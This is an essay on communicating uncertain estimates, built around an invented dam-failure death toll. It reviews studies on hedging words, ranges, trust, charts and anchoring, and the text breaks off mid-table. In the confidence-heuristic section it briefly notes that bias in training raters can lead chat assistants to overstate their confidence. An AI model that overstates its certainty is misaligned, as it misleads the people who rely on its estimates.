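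A model can define a word well and still use it badly. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models attach such phrases to their answers, then gave each phrase the value that best predicted whether the answers were correct. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the values were very different from the averages that people assign to the phrases:

| Phrase | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
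|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

A reader would trust a "very likely" answer more than an "I think" answer, but in the fitted values for GPT-4o, "I think" answers are right more often. The exact figures deserve little weight, because several phrases in the full list share exactly the same value, and the 0% for "likely", which would mean that every answer using the word was wrong, probably reflects a small number of examples. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, the results suggest that a model's choice of hedging word can be a poor guide to how often it is right, whatever meaning the model gives for the word.

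Developers can try to reduce this mismatch. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that takes a model's measured confidence and picks the hedging phrase that people, on average, associate with that level. This helps only if the measured confidence is accurate, and individual readers will still differ from the average. A percentage avoids the need to turn confidence into words, but *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of confidence indicators in chatbots, notes that people can find percentages hard to interpret and act on.

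### What readers picture inside a range

A range consists of two numbers, and readers have to imagine the rest of the distribution. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which people imagined very different distributions. Some thought every value in the range was equally likely. People who were better with numbers, or who saw a best estimate along with the range, more often pictured something close to a bell curve.

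For a range as lopsided as the one for the dam, a bell curve can be as misleading as a flat line. Suppose the official sees only "300 to 30,000 deaths" and wants to know how likely a toll above 10,000 is:

| What the official pictures | Chance of more than 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| All tolls from 300 to 30,000 equally likely | 67% |
| A bell curve on an ordinary scale, centred midway | 72% |
| A bell curve on a log scale, as the model intended | 19% |

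If a one-in-five chance were enough to justify the agreement, the official would pay for it in all three cases, but would be badly wrong about the odds in two of them. Adding the best estimate of 3,000 helps because it shows that the middle of the distribution is far below 15,000, but it doesn't show how quickly the probability falls above 3,000. The model could therefore add that there is an even chance of a toll between 1,200 and 7,700, and about a one-in-five chance of more than 10,000.

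An official with a stake in the answer may interpret the range in the way that suits them. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected which values they thought most likely within an ambiguous range. Differences in numeracy and reasoning ability did not account for the effect. A developer who wants to build houses below the dam might focus on 300 deaths, while a campaigner who wants the reservoir drained might focus on 30,000. The bias weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, which is another reason to say how likely the different values in the range are.

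An adviser who uses a label such as "high uncertainty" should still give the numbers. According to *Making sense of uncertainty* (2012), labels drew attention to uncertainty that people might otherwise have overlooked, but some participants gave them too much weight and made choices that went against their own values. Participants were better at judging specific outcomes when they had numerical ranges.

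### Values just outside the range

The toll has a 5% chance of exceeding the upper end of the dam range, but readers tend to treat such a point as the line between a right forecast and a wrong one. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 people about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50% probability to a distance of 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90% probability to 2 to 9 km. Both forecasts could come from the same bell curve. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km. On a seven-point scale of correctness, they rated the 90% forecast 6.1 on average and the 50% forecast 3.2, although outcomes should fall outside a 50% range half the time.

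Where the outcome fell within the range hardly affected how correct people thought a forecast was. In another experiment, a hydrologist predicted that a lake would rise by 20 to 60 cm. Participants rated the forecast about equally correct whether the lake rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, and much less correct when it rose by 70 cm. A wide range could also make up for a worse best estimate. When a flood spread 8 km, participants preferred a forecast of 2 to 8 km (best estimate 5 km) over a forecast of 5 to 7 km (best estimate 6 km).

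By this standard, the dam estimate would be right if 29,000 people died and wrong if 31,000 did. An adviser could therefore look more accurate by widening the range. Participants gave these ratings after learning the outcome, so the experiments do not show that an official planning ahead would assume that no more than 30,000 people could die. But a planner might still make that mistake, especially if the model's answer labels 30,000 the "maximum".

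Readers may misread a range even when it is labelled "90%". Teigen cites evidence that people pay little attention to confidence levels: software developers who estimated how long tasks would take gave equally wide ranges whether researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. Some less numerate readers also assume that a narrower range is more probable. The model can instead say that the toll would be higher than 30,000 in about one case in 20.

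People treat an upper bound less strictly when it is stated with "can". In the last of the boundary experiments, most participants chose 60 cm as the amount by which the lake "can" rise. When it then rose by 70 cm, they still rated that forecast as fairly accurate. But people use "can" for the top of a range however improbable it is. If batteries last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people say a battery "can" last 3.5 hours, even if only 5% to 10% of them do. "A failure could kill 30,000 people" is therefore true but doesn't indicate how likely that many deaths are.

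When people are shown a range and pick an "improbable" value, they tend to choose one beyond its end, such as a sea-level rise of 1 m when the forecast is 50 to 90 cm. An official who reads that 20,000 deaths would be "unlikely" might therefore conclude that the model's results exclude that number. Teigen cites a recommendation to give the number first and then the word, as in "a 20% chance, so unlikely".

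### "More than 300 deaths"

When an adviser gives only one end of a range, a lower bound makes the quantity seem large and an upper bound makes it seem small. The model assigns 95% probability to each of "more than 300 deaths" and "fewer than 30,000 deaths", but the two statements leave very different impressions. In Teigen's example, "more than 100" students at a lecture suggests a nearly full hall and "less than 150" suggests empty seats, although both could describe the same lecture.

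Readers also expect the true value to be close to the bound. If a scientist predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees", people assume the scientist expects something like 1.7 degrees, since anyone expecting far more would have given a higher figure. An official who hears "more than 300 deaths" might therefore prepare for 400 when the median estimate is 3,000. A one-sided statement works much better with a probability attached, such as "a 20% chance of more than 10,000 deaths", because the reader doesn't have to guess how far beyond the bound the speaker's estimate lies.

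### Exact and round numbers

A computer simulation of the dam might produce a median of 3,127 deaths. Ulmer and colleagues explain that in ordinary conversation, people take round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact. Saying 50 when the figure is 52 is usually acceptable, but saying 52 when it is 50 can seem misleading. "3,127 deaths" therefore sounds like a count of named victims, or at least the result of a very detailed study.

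The model's own distribution gives only about a 10% chance that the toll would be between 2,500 and 3,500, so even the 3 in "3,000" is probably wrong. Rounding 3,127 to 3,000 changes it by 4%, which is trivial when the true value could be ten times higher. Rounding the range from "312 to 28,746" to "300 to 30,000" also loses no useful information, and it avoids implying that the limits are known precisely.

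Rounding can mislead. If a planner rounds every input to one digit before multiplying, the errors can accumulate. A factor of 1.49 becomes 1, and three such factors make the result more than three times too small. It is better to round only at the end of the calculation. Rounding can also hide a comparison. If a new warning system would reduce the estimate from 3,400 deaths to 2,600, both figures round to 3,000 and the reduction no longer shows. The AI adviser should then report the difference itself, because the two estimates share much of their uncertainty and the reduction may be known better than either total. A small probability, such as a 0.4% yearly chance of failure, should never be rounded to 0%.

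A round figure doesn't tell the reader how rough it is. "About 3,000" could mean 2,900 to 3,100 or 300 to 30,000, and most people would assume a range much closer to the first.

### Charts and log scales

A chart can show the shape of the distribution as well as its ends. Dieckmann and colleagues found in their 2015 studies that even simple graphics led readers to interpret a range more similarly.

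A quantile dot plot represents a distribution as a fixed number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability, so that readers can count dots instead of judging areas. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) found that people's estimates of bus arrival probabilities varied slightly less with dot plots than with smooth curves. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) then tested decisions. Participants decided when to leave for a bus and could earn more by choosing well. With 50 dots, their choices earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than when they saw no uncertainty information. Written statements of uncertainty worked less well, and their usefulness depended on which probability they gave. Likewise, in the dam example, a sentence about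 the chance of more than 10,000 deaths is useful only if 10,000 is near the official's threshold.

Animated draws show one simulated outcome after another, so a viewer might see 900 deaths, then 5,000, then 2,000, then 26,000. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) compared them with error bars and violin plots, whose width shows how likely each value is. Viewers were much more accurate with animation when comparing two or three uncertain quantities. For most questions about a single quantity, all three displays worked about equally well. Animation would therefore be more useful for deciding which of two dams to repair first than for showing the range for one dam.

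Error bars mislead readers when they are drawn on a solid bar. Newman and Scholl (2012), in *Bar Graphs Depicting Averages Are Perceptually Misinterpreted*, found that people thought values inside the bar were more likely than values above it that were equally far from its top. A solid bar up to 3,000 deaths could therefore make higher tolls seem less likely than they are. A dot at 3,000 with a line from 300 to 30,000 avoids the problem.

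On an ordinary axis from 0 to 30,000, the median sits a tenth of the way along the line, and about four-fifths of the probability is crowded into the first third. A log scale spreads the distribution out evenly, but many people misread log scales. In an American experiment, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed people the same COVID-19 deaths on either a log scale or an ordinary one (*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). Only 41% of those shown the log scale answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with 84% of those shown the ordinary scale.

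Those graphs showed growth over time, so readers may misread a range at a different rate, but they would probably make a similar mistake. The two halves of the dam range look equally long on a log scale, so a reader who judges by distance will underestimate how bad the upper end is. None of these chart experiments tested a range spanning a factor of 100, so recommending any design here relies partly on inference from easier problems.

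### The dam estimate in three formats

Some chat assistants can draw charts, but text and simple tables work almost everywhere, including in an email that the official sends on. The model could put its estimate entirely in words:

> If the dam failed, it would probably kill thousands of people. More than 10,000 deaths is unlikely but possible.

It could use numbers, with a word added only after its number:

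> The middle estimate is about 3,000 deaths. There is a 90% chance that the toll would be between 300 and 30,000, and about a 5% chance that it would be higher. There is a 50% chance that it would be between 1,200 and 7,700, and about a 20% chance (unlikely, but far from negligible) that it would be more than 10,000.

Or it could make a dot plot from a table, in which each dot is one chance in 20:

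| Deaths if the dam fails | Chances in 20 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 | ● |
| 300 to 1,000 | ●●● |
| 1,000 to 3,000 | ●●●●●● |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | ●●●●●● |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | ●●● |
| More than 30,000 | ● |

The version in words is the quickest to read, but it leaves out the probability, which the official needs most. Someone who takes "unlikely" to mean 5% and someone who takes it to mean 35% could reasonably make opposite decisions about the standing agreement. The numerical version states that probability, but the reader has to absorb nine figures in three sentences.

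The table has the advantages of a log scale without an axis to misread, because each middle row covers tolls about three times as high as the row before and states them in ordinary numbers. The official can count four dots above 10,000, and the two outer rows show that the range has no hard ends. The table's weakness is that its rows fix the thresholds in advance. If the region's hospitals could cope with only 5,000 deaths, the official could not read the chance of a higher toll from the dots, and the model would have to add that it is about 36%.

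## Whether a stated range makes people trust and follow an adviser less

An official may understand that the dam's failure could kill between 300 and 30,000 people, and still think less of an adviser who can't be more exact. Many advisers expect this reaction. Journalists often leave uncertainty out of their stories, and doctors are reluctant to tell patients how uncertain the evidence is. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine wrote in a report on science communication that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty". Researchers have tested this claim on tens of thousands of people, mostly with human experts, official bodies or statistical models as the adviser.

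### The confidence heuristic

In 2004 the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone described a "confidence heuristic", the habit of assuming that whoever sounds more confident knows more. The habit is reasonable up to a point, since people who know a subject well can usually be more exact about it. It fails when an adviser sounds surer than the evidence allows and the listener has no way to check. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice ...?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) summarises earlier research which found that people tend to prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they can't easily find out who was right. An official asking about a dam that has never failed can't easily find out which adviser is right.

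The heuristic gives advisers a reason to overstate their confidence. Much overconfidence is sincere, but some advisers knowingly exaggerate because they expect it to persuade people. Competition strengthens this incentive, since people choosing between advisers are more likely to pick the one with the more precise estimate. The raters who help train chat assistants are also biased against hedging, so training can lead a model to overstate its confidence too.

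Much of this evidence concerns how sure an adviser sounds. People react quite differently when an adviser states a number plainly and puts a range around it.

### Ranges compared with vague caveats

Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers left in India, or global warming. A third saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another third also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest saw the estimate with a warning that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust in the number and in the report's writers from 1 to 7.

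| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to either kind of trust, and the caveat lowered both. People also thought the number was more uncertain when they read the caveat than when they saw the range, perhaps because the range was only about 5% either way and those who read the caveat imagined a larger error.

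Across the four online experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the caveat. Trust in the source fell by 0.21 standard deviations with a caveat and by only 0.03 with a range, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The way a range is written also affects trust. The third experiment tested seven ways to convey uncertainty about a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000. Trust in the number hardly changed when the text gave the estimate followed by "range between 17,000 and 215,000". It dropped by about half a point when the text gave the same range without the estimate, or wrote the margin as "±99,000". Calling the figure "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it didn't make readers see the number as more uncertain either. An adviser who says "an estimated 3,000 deaths" may therefore keep the official's trust only because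 the official hasn't noticed the uncertainty.

The fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the European Union, and a sample of 1,050 people chosen to match the UK population. People with negative views of immigration trusted the official figures less, but a range or a caveat affected them no differently from anyone else.

In the fifth experiment, in October 2019, the BBC News website showed visitors one of three versions of a real story. The versions gave the unemployment rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, the range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. This is the most realistic of the five tests, although the readers had volunteered and the range was very narrow.

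#### The COVID-19 follow-up

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a frightening subject, COVID-19, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Between March and May 2020, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat significantly reduced trust in the people who had produced the number, by 0.12 points. The effects on trust in the number were similar in most countries, but the range lowered it more in South Korea.

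A second study gave 2,309 people in the UK either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the following week. Some people saw only the estimate, and others also saw a range. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The ranges didn't significantly affect trust in the numbers or their source, whether the figure was current or a forecast. But people who saw a range rated the number as no more uncertain than people who didn't, so some of them may not have taken in the range.

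However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing projected COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number.

Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable. An official who learns that the toll could be anywhere from 300 to 30,000 should rely less on the figure of 3,000 than one who has seen only that figure. But the range should not make the official trust the adviser less, because admitting uncertainty is more honest than hiding it.

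#### Reactions that the averages hide

A small average effect can hide strong reactions in both directions. In early research by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic on environmental health risks, most participants thought a government agency was being honest when it discussed a range. In a similar follow-up study, participants were evenly split on honesty, and about a third thought the range made the government seem less competent. In a later analysis of several such studies, covered in the review by van der Bles and colleagues, between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. At those rates, an adviser who gives a range to a committee of ten should expect one or two members to think it shows dishonesty or incompetence.

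A confident statement can also reduce trust later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 UK adults either a certain or an uncertain version of a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. All of them then read conflicting information. Those who had seen the certain version lost more trust in the government and became less willing to be vaccinated. Similarly, an official who has heard only "3,000 deaths" may feel misled when an engineer later estimates 9,000, and would have less reason to feel that way after hearing the range.

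### Confident advisers and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished between advisers who sound unsure and advice that is itself uncertain. In 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event, such as a sports match, and either rated it or chose between two advisers. Participants gave worse ratings when advisers said they were "not sure", but not when advisers gave a range or a probability, or called one outcome "more likely" than another. When participants had to choose, they were more likely to pick the adviser whose advice was uncertain.

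Two advisers with the same knowledge could say "I'm really not sure, but maybe 3,000" and "there is a 90% chance that the toll would be between 300 and 30,000." These results suggest that people would respect an adviser less for using the first wording, but probably not for using the second, if they react to such a wide range as they do to ordinary ones.

#### Whether people follow the advice

The 2023 paper measured whether people followed advice, because they may praise an adviser's honesty and then ignore the advice. Its 12 studies had 17,615 participants, who could earn small bonuses for accuracy. In the largest, 3,842 people predicted the total points in each of 13 American football games. They then saw a statistical model's prediction, for example 45 points. Half of them also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. For each game, all participants chose whether to submit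 their own prediction or the model's.

Participants chose the model's prediction 30.4% of the time without a range and 33.1% with one. Adding a range had a positive effect in 11 of the 12 studies, and the effect was statistically significant in seven. The gains were small, typically about three percentage points in the sports studies and six in a study where participants guessed other people's preferences, such as how many out of 100 preferred cats to dogs. In the football study, participants still kept their own prediction about two-thirds of the time, although the model's predictions were more accurate on average.

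On 10 July 2020, Gaertig and Simmons told 3,622 people that COVID-19 had killed 133,290 people in the United States so far, and asked them to predict the total on 1 August. Each participant then saw a forecast from one of 16 real models and could revise their answer. One forecast, for example, was 146,000 deaths, and half of the people who saw it also read that there was a 95% chance that the total would be between 140,000 and 158,000. On average, people who saw only the forecast moved 48% of the way from their first answer to the model's, and people who also saw the range moved 52% of the way.

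Ranges seem to work partly by making the advice look more accurate. In the study about preferences, participants rated the adviser's same predictions as more accurate when they came with a range. Their opinion of their own predictions didn't change.

A range can also make bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, the adviser's predictions were random, and participants would have done better to ignore them. Adding a range raised the share who followed them from 31.1% to 35.4%. Showing participants how the adviser had done on 15 earlier games did not remove this effect. Anyone can attach a range to a guess, so an official should not treat one as a sign that the adviser is competent.

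#### When the reader's own guess is inside the range

In the COVID-19 study, the effect of showing the model's range depended on whether a person's first guess fell inside it. About three-quarters of people had guessed outside the range, and seeing it increased how far they moved toward the model's estimate, from 49% to 56% of the distance. For the rest, seeing the range reduced the movement from 43% to 37%. They could see that their own figure was plausible according to the model, so they had less reason to abandon it.

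The pattern was weaker elsewhere. In seven of the nine sports studies that allowed the comparison, people whose guess was inside the range still followed the advice slightly more when they saw the range, but the difference was significant in only two. Gaertig and Simmons did not plan these comparisons in advance, so the results are only suggestive.

### Wide ranges beside narrow ones

These experiments all compared an estimate that had a range with one that didn't. An official who consults two advisers may instead have to compare a wide range with a narrow one. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, studied this comparison in five experiments with 923 people. Participants read predictions from two teams of climate scientists, one of which might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other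 2.2 to 5.4°C.

The wider range contains the narrower one, so it can't be less likely to be correct. Yet when asked which prediction was more likely or more certain to be correct, only about 40% of participants chose the wider range, and about 25% chose the narrower one. When asked which prediction "conveys more certainty", most chose the narrower range. On average, participants also rated the team with the narrower range as somewhat more expert.

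Løhre and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two meanings of certainty. A wide range is more certain to contain the true value, but it leaves the reader less certain what that value is. In a sixth experiment, they explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo. The students found it more natural to link wide ranges with uncertainty than with certainty, though the average difference was only 0.42 points on a seven-point scale.

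These results are compatible with the finding that ranges make advice more persuasive. A reader who sees only one range has nothing to compare it with and may take it as a sign of care. When there are two, the reader can use their widths to judge which adviser knows more. If one AI model gives the official a range of 300 to 30,000 and another gives 2,000 to 5,000, the official will probably trust the second, even if it is merely overconfident.

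Stating a range's probability helps. Løhre and colleagues cite a study in which most people thought a wide range with a 90% probability was more certain than a narrow one with a 50% probability. They also suggest giving both ranges, to serve both readers who want precision and readers who want reliability. For the dam, the adviser would give the 50% range of 1,200 to 7,700 beside the 90% range.

### Chance, missing knowledge and disagreement

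People may accept a range more readily when they think the outcome depends on chance. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 299 people to compare two financial advisers. One predicted that an investment would be worth $6,000 in ten years, the other $5,000 to $7,000. Participants also rated how random the investment's value was and how much a well-informed person could know about it in advance. The more random they thought it was, the more credible they found the adviser who gave a range (a correlation of 0.43). The pattern was similar for contractors' bids and climate projections.

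These are only correlations, and participants in the COVID-19 follow-up trusted the numbers for current deaths and forecasts about equally. Still, an official who thinks a competent engineer could simply calculate the death toll may read a range of 300 to 30,000 as a sign that the adviser hasn't done the work. The adviser can respond by explaining how much of the range's width comes from chance and how much from missing information.

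Telling people that experts disagree does more harm than giving them a range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Disagreement among scientists or conflict in the evidence accounted for most of the negative effects, such as lower credibility or weaker belief in the claim, and never had a positive overall effect. Statements about gaps in knowledge had mixed results. Gustafson and Rice report only positive effects or none for ranges and probabilities.

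That last conclusion is a little too strong. Their own table includes an experiment by Johnson and Slovic in which ranges raised trust but lowered ratings of expertise. In another, on the side effects of medicines, only the widest range tested affected credibility and perceived risk. Many of the experiments were also small, which makes their results less reliable.

Suppose three advisers put the dam's death toll at 800, 3,000 and 20,000. An official will probably trust all three less if told "the experts disagree" than if given one combined range. But the disagreement helps the official judge the quality of the evidence, and hiding it to protect the advisers' credibility would be misleading. A reasonable compromise is to give the combined range first and then explain which assumption the advisers disagree about.

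### From modest ranges to a factor of 100

Most of the ranges in these experiments were much narrower than the one for the dam.

| Quantity | Range | Upper bound divided by lower | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK unemployment rate | 3.7% to 4.1% | 1.1 | van der Bles and colleagues |
| US COVID-19 deaths by 1 August 2020 | 140,000 to 158,000 | 1.1 | Gaertig and Simmons |
| Points in a football game | 30 to 60 | 2 | Gaertig and Simmons |
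| Daily UK COVID-19 deaths, forecast | 371 to 1,081 | 2.9 | Kerr and colleagues |
| Share of older patients needing hospital care | 10% to 34% | 3.4 | Kerr and colleagues |
| Global warming | 1.1 to 6.4°C | 5.8 | Løhre and colleagues |
| Fall in UK unemployment | 17,000 to 215,000 | 12.6 | van der Bles and colleagues |
| Deaths if the invented dam fails | 300 to 30,000 | 100 | |

Even the range for the fall in unemployment is less extreme than it looks. Its upper bound is less than twice the estimate of 116,000, whereas the dam's upper bound is ten times its estimate.

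The advice about format probably also applies to highly uncertain estimates. A vague caveat leaves the reader to guess the size of the error, and that guess could be much further off when the real range spans a factor of 100. Giving a best estimate with the range should also matter more when the range is that wide.

We can be much less confident that a range as wide as the dam's would barely reduce trust in the adviser. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, doubling the range for the number of unemployed people made no clear difference to trust. But the doubled range was still only 1,342,000 to 1,626,000, and the researchers suspect that readers couldn't tell whether that was wide or narrow. Anyone could tell that the dam's range is wide. Gaertig and Simmons found that 75% and 95% ranges were equally persuasive, but they limit their conclusion to ranges narrow enough to be informative.

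An official may well put a range of 300 to 30,000 deaths in that category. The adviser can then explain what the range implies for the decision. When the whole range lies on one side of the decision threshold, the adviser can firmly recommend a course of action and still say that the death toll is uncertain. For example, if an evacuation is worthwhile above 200 deaths, the adviser can recommend evacuating. This fits the 2018 finding that people rate hesitant advisers lower but do not penalize uncertain advice, although those studies did not test this kind of recommendation.

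The small gain in persuasiveness could disappear or reverse. The dam range would include almost any figure the official already had in mind, and in the COVID-19 study, people whose own estimate fell inside the range revised it less when they saw the range. An official who had guessed 500 deaths might keep that figure because it is inside the range, although the model gives only about a 10% chance of a toll that low. The adviser can reduce this risk by stating the chance of a toll below 500 along with the two ends of the range.

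Participants in all 12 of the 2023 studies made their own prediction before they saw the advice. Many officials would ask an AI model about the dam because they had no figure of their own, so the model's estimate would be the first number they saw.

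## How the first number shifts the judgement that follows

An official who asks about the dam with no figure in mind will probably build an estimate around the first number that appears. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it occurs even when the number is obviously meaningless. In the classic experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

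The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in rising order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little. An official who starts from the valley's 60,000 residents and subtracts those who would escape or survive could subtract too few and end with an estimate that is too high.

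Tversky and Kahneman argue that people underestimate the risk that a complicated system will fail because they start from the chance that a single part fails and adjust too little. If each of a dam's 20 gates and valves has an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%. Someone who makes this mistake will start from 1% and guess a much lower figure.

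### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned the effect into a number. One group estimated each quantity without an anchor. The researchers took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as a low and a high anchor, and other participants judged whether the true value was above or below one of them before giving an estimate. The index is

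(median after the high anchor − median after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is the difference between the median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the estimates move as far apart as the anchors. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* recounts a question about the length of the Mississippi. The anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles and the median estimates were 300 and 1,500, so the index is 1,200 / 1,930 = 0.62.

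This formula works badly for quantities that span orders of magnitude. Suppose one group of officials sees an anchor of 300 deaths and estimates 1,000, while another sees 30,000 and estimates 6,000. The ordinary index is only 0.17, although the second group expects six times as many deaths. On a log scale, the index is

ln(6,000 / 1,000) / ln(30,000 / 300) = ln(6) / ln(100) = 0.39

Which anchor looks stronger can depend on the scale. People who saw no anchor gave a median estimate of 800 miles for the length of the Mississippi. On an ordinary scale, the low anchor of 70 miles moved estimates 68% of the way from 800 to the anchor, and the high anchor of 2,000 miles moved them 58% of the way. On a log scale, the low anchor moved them 40% of the way and the high anchor 69%.

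The basic anchoring effect is well established. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the ten effects that appeared consistently.

### Bias and learning

Moving towards a number can be reasonable. If the official's first guess is 500 deaths and a better-informed adviser says 3,000, the official should move a long way, though how far depends on how accurate each of them is. Participants who watched a wheel of fortune had no such reason to move. The Mississippi case is less clear, because some people may have reasonably taken the question "more or less than 2,000 miles?" as a hint that the answer was near 2,000.

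To demonstrate bias, a study must use numbers that carry no information or show that people shift their estimates towards a number further than accuracy justifies. A useful design tells some participants that a number is random and others that the same number comes from a reliable source. Any shift towards the number among participants told it is random is bias, while a larger shift among those told it is reliable is a sign of good judgement, at least when the source is in fact reliable.

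### Why anchors work, and where to put the range

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move towards a more plausible value and stop too soon. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder and colleagues, 2017) defends stopping early as a sensible way to save mental effort.

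In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that selective recall explains anchoring. Considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts then shape the estimate (as summarised in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025). Strack and Mussweiler found that people took longer to produce an estimate after an absurd anchor. This fits their account, because people can reject an absurd number without recalling anything about the subject, so they have no facts ready when they have to make an estimate.

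Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 that an anchor changes people's sense of the scale, not their beliefs about what they are judging. After hearing "30,000 deaths", an official might estimate 10,000 deaths instead of 5,000 while imagining the same disaster. In 2019, Joshua Lewis, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. Their participants were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the task limited adjustments to 6 than when the limit was 15.

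These explanations make different predictions about an adviser who gives the dam range before, after or instead of the median:

| Explanation | Range, then 3,000 | 3,000, then range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | The official starts from 300, and the median corrects part of the error | The official starts from 3,000 and allows too little for other tolls | The official starts from 300 and ends too low |
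| Selective recall | Both mild and terrible floods come to mind | Floods that killed about 3,000 come to mind first | Both mild and terrible floods come to mind |
| Changed sense of scale | 3,000 seems modest after 30,000 | 30,000 seems enormous after 3,000 | 10,000 seems moderate |
| Reluctance to adjust far | The wide range makes large departures from 3,000 feel acceptable | The same, if the official hasn't already settled on a figure | The official chooses the middle, perhaps 15,000 |

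The explanations differ most on the effect of giving a range without a median, which could leave the official's estimate far too low or far too high. Giving the median as well reduces both risks. The explanations don't settle whether the range or the median should come first, and more than one of them may be partly right.

Some evidence suggests that people make their own ranges too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman asked people for values that the true figure had a 10% chance of falling below, or a 10% chance of exceeding. The true figure fell beyond these values 24% of the time, so an 80% range built from them would have held it only about half the time. They attribute this partly to people starting from a best guess and moving too little in each direction. They also predict that people will give less extreme answers when judging the probability of a stated value. An engineer who would give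 too narrow a range might therefore do better if asked, "How likely are more than 10,000 deaths?"

The precision of the anchor may matter too. Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy reported in 2008 that people adjust less from a precise number than from a round one. When participants in one scenario guessed what a television had cost the retailer, they stayed closer to a precise retail price than to a round price of $5,000, possibly because a round number leads people to think in larger steps. An official's estimate might therefore stay closer to "3,127 deaths" than to "about 3,000", although there is much less evidence for this effect than for anchoring in general.

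### Anchoring on an AI's figure

Most classic experiments used arbitrary numbers and ordinary volunteers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) instead asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. In each round, the experts had a limit of ten seconds per image on half the images.

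Rosbach and colleagues then calculated how well the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's figure predicted the final estimate. Across all the images, the earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
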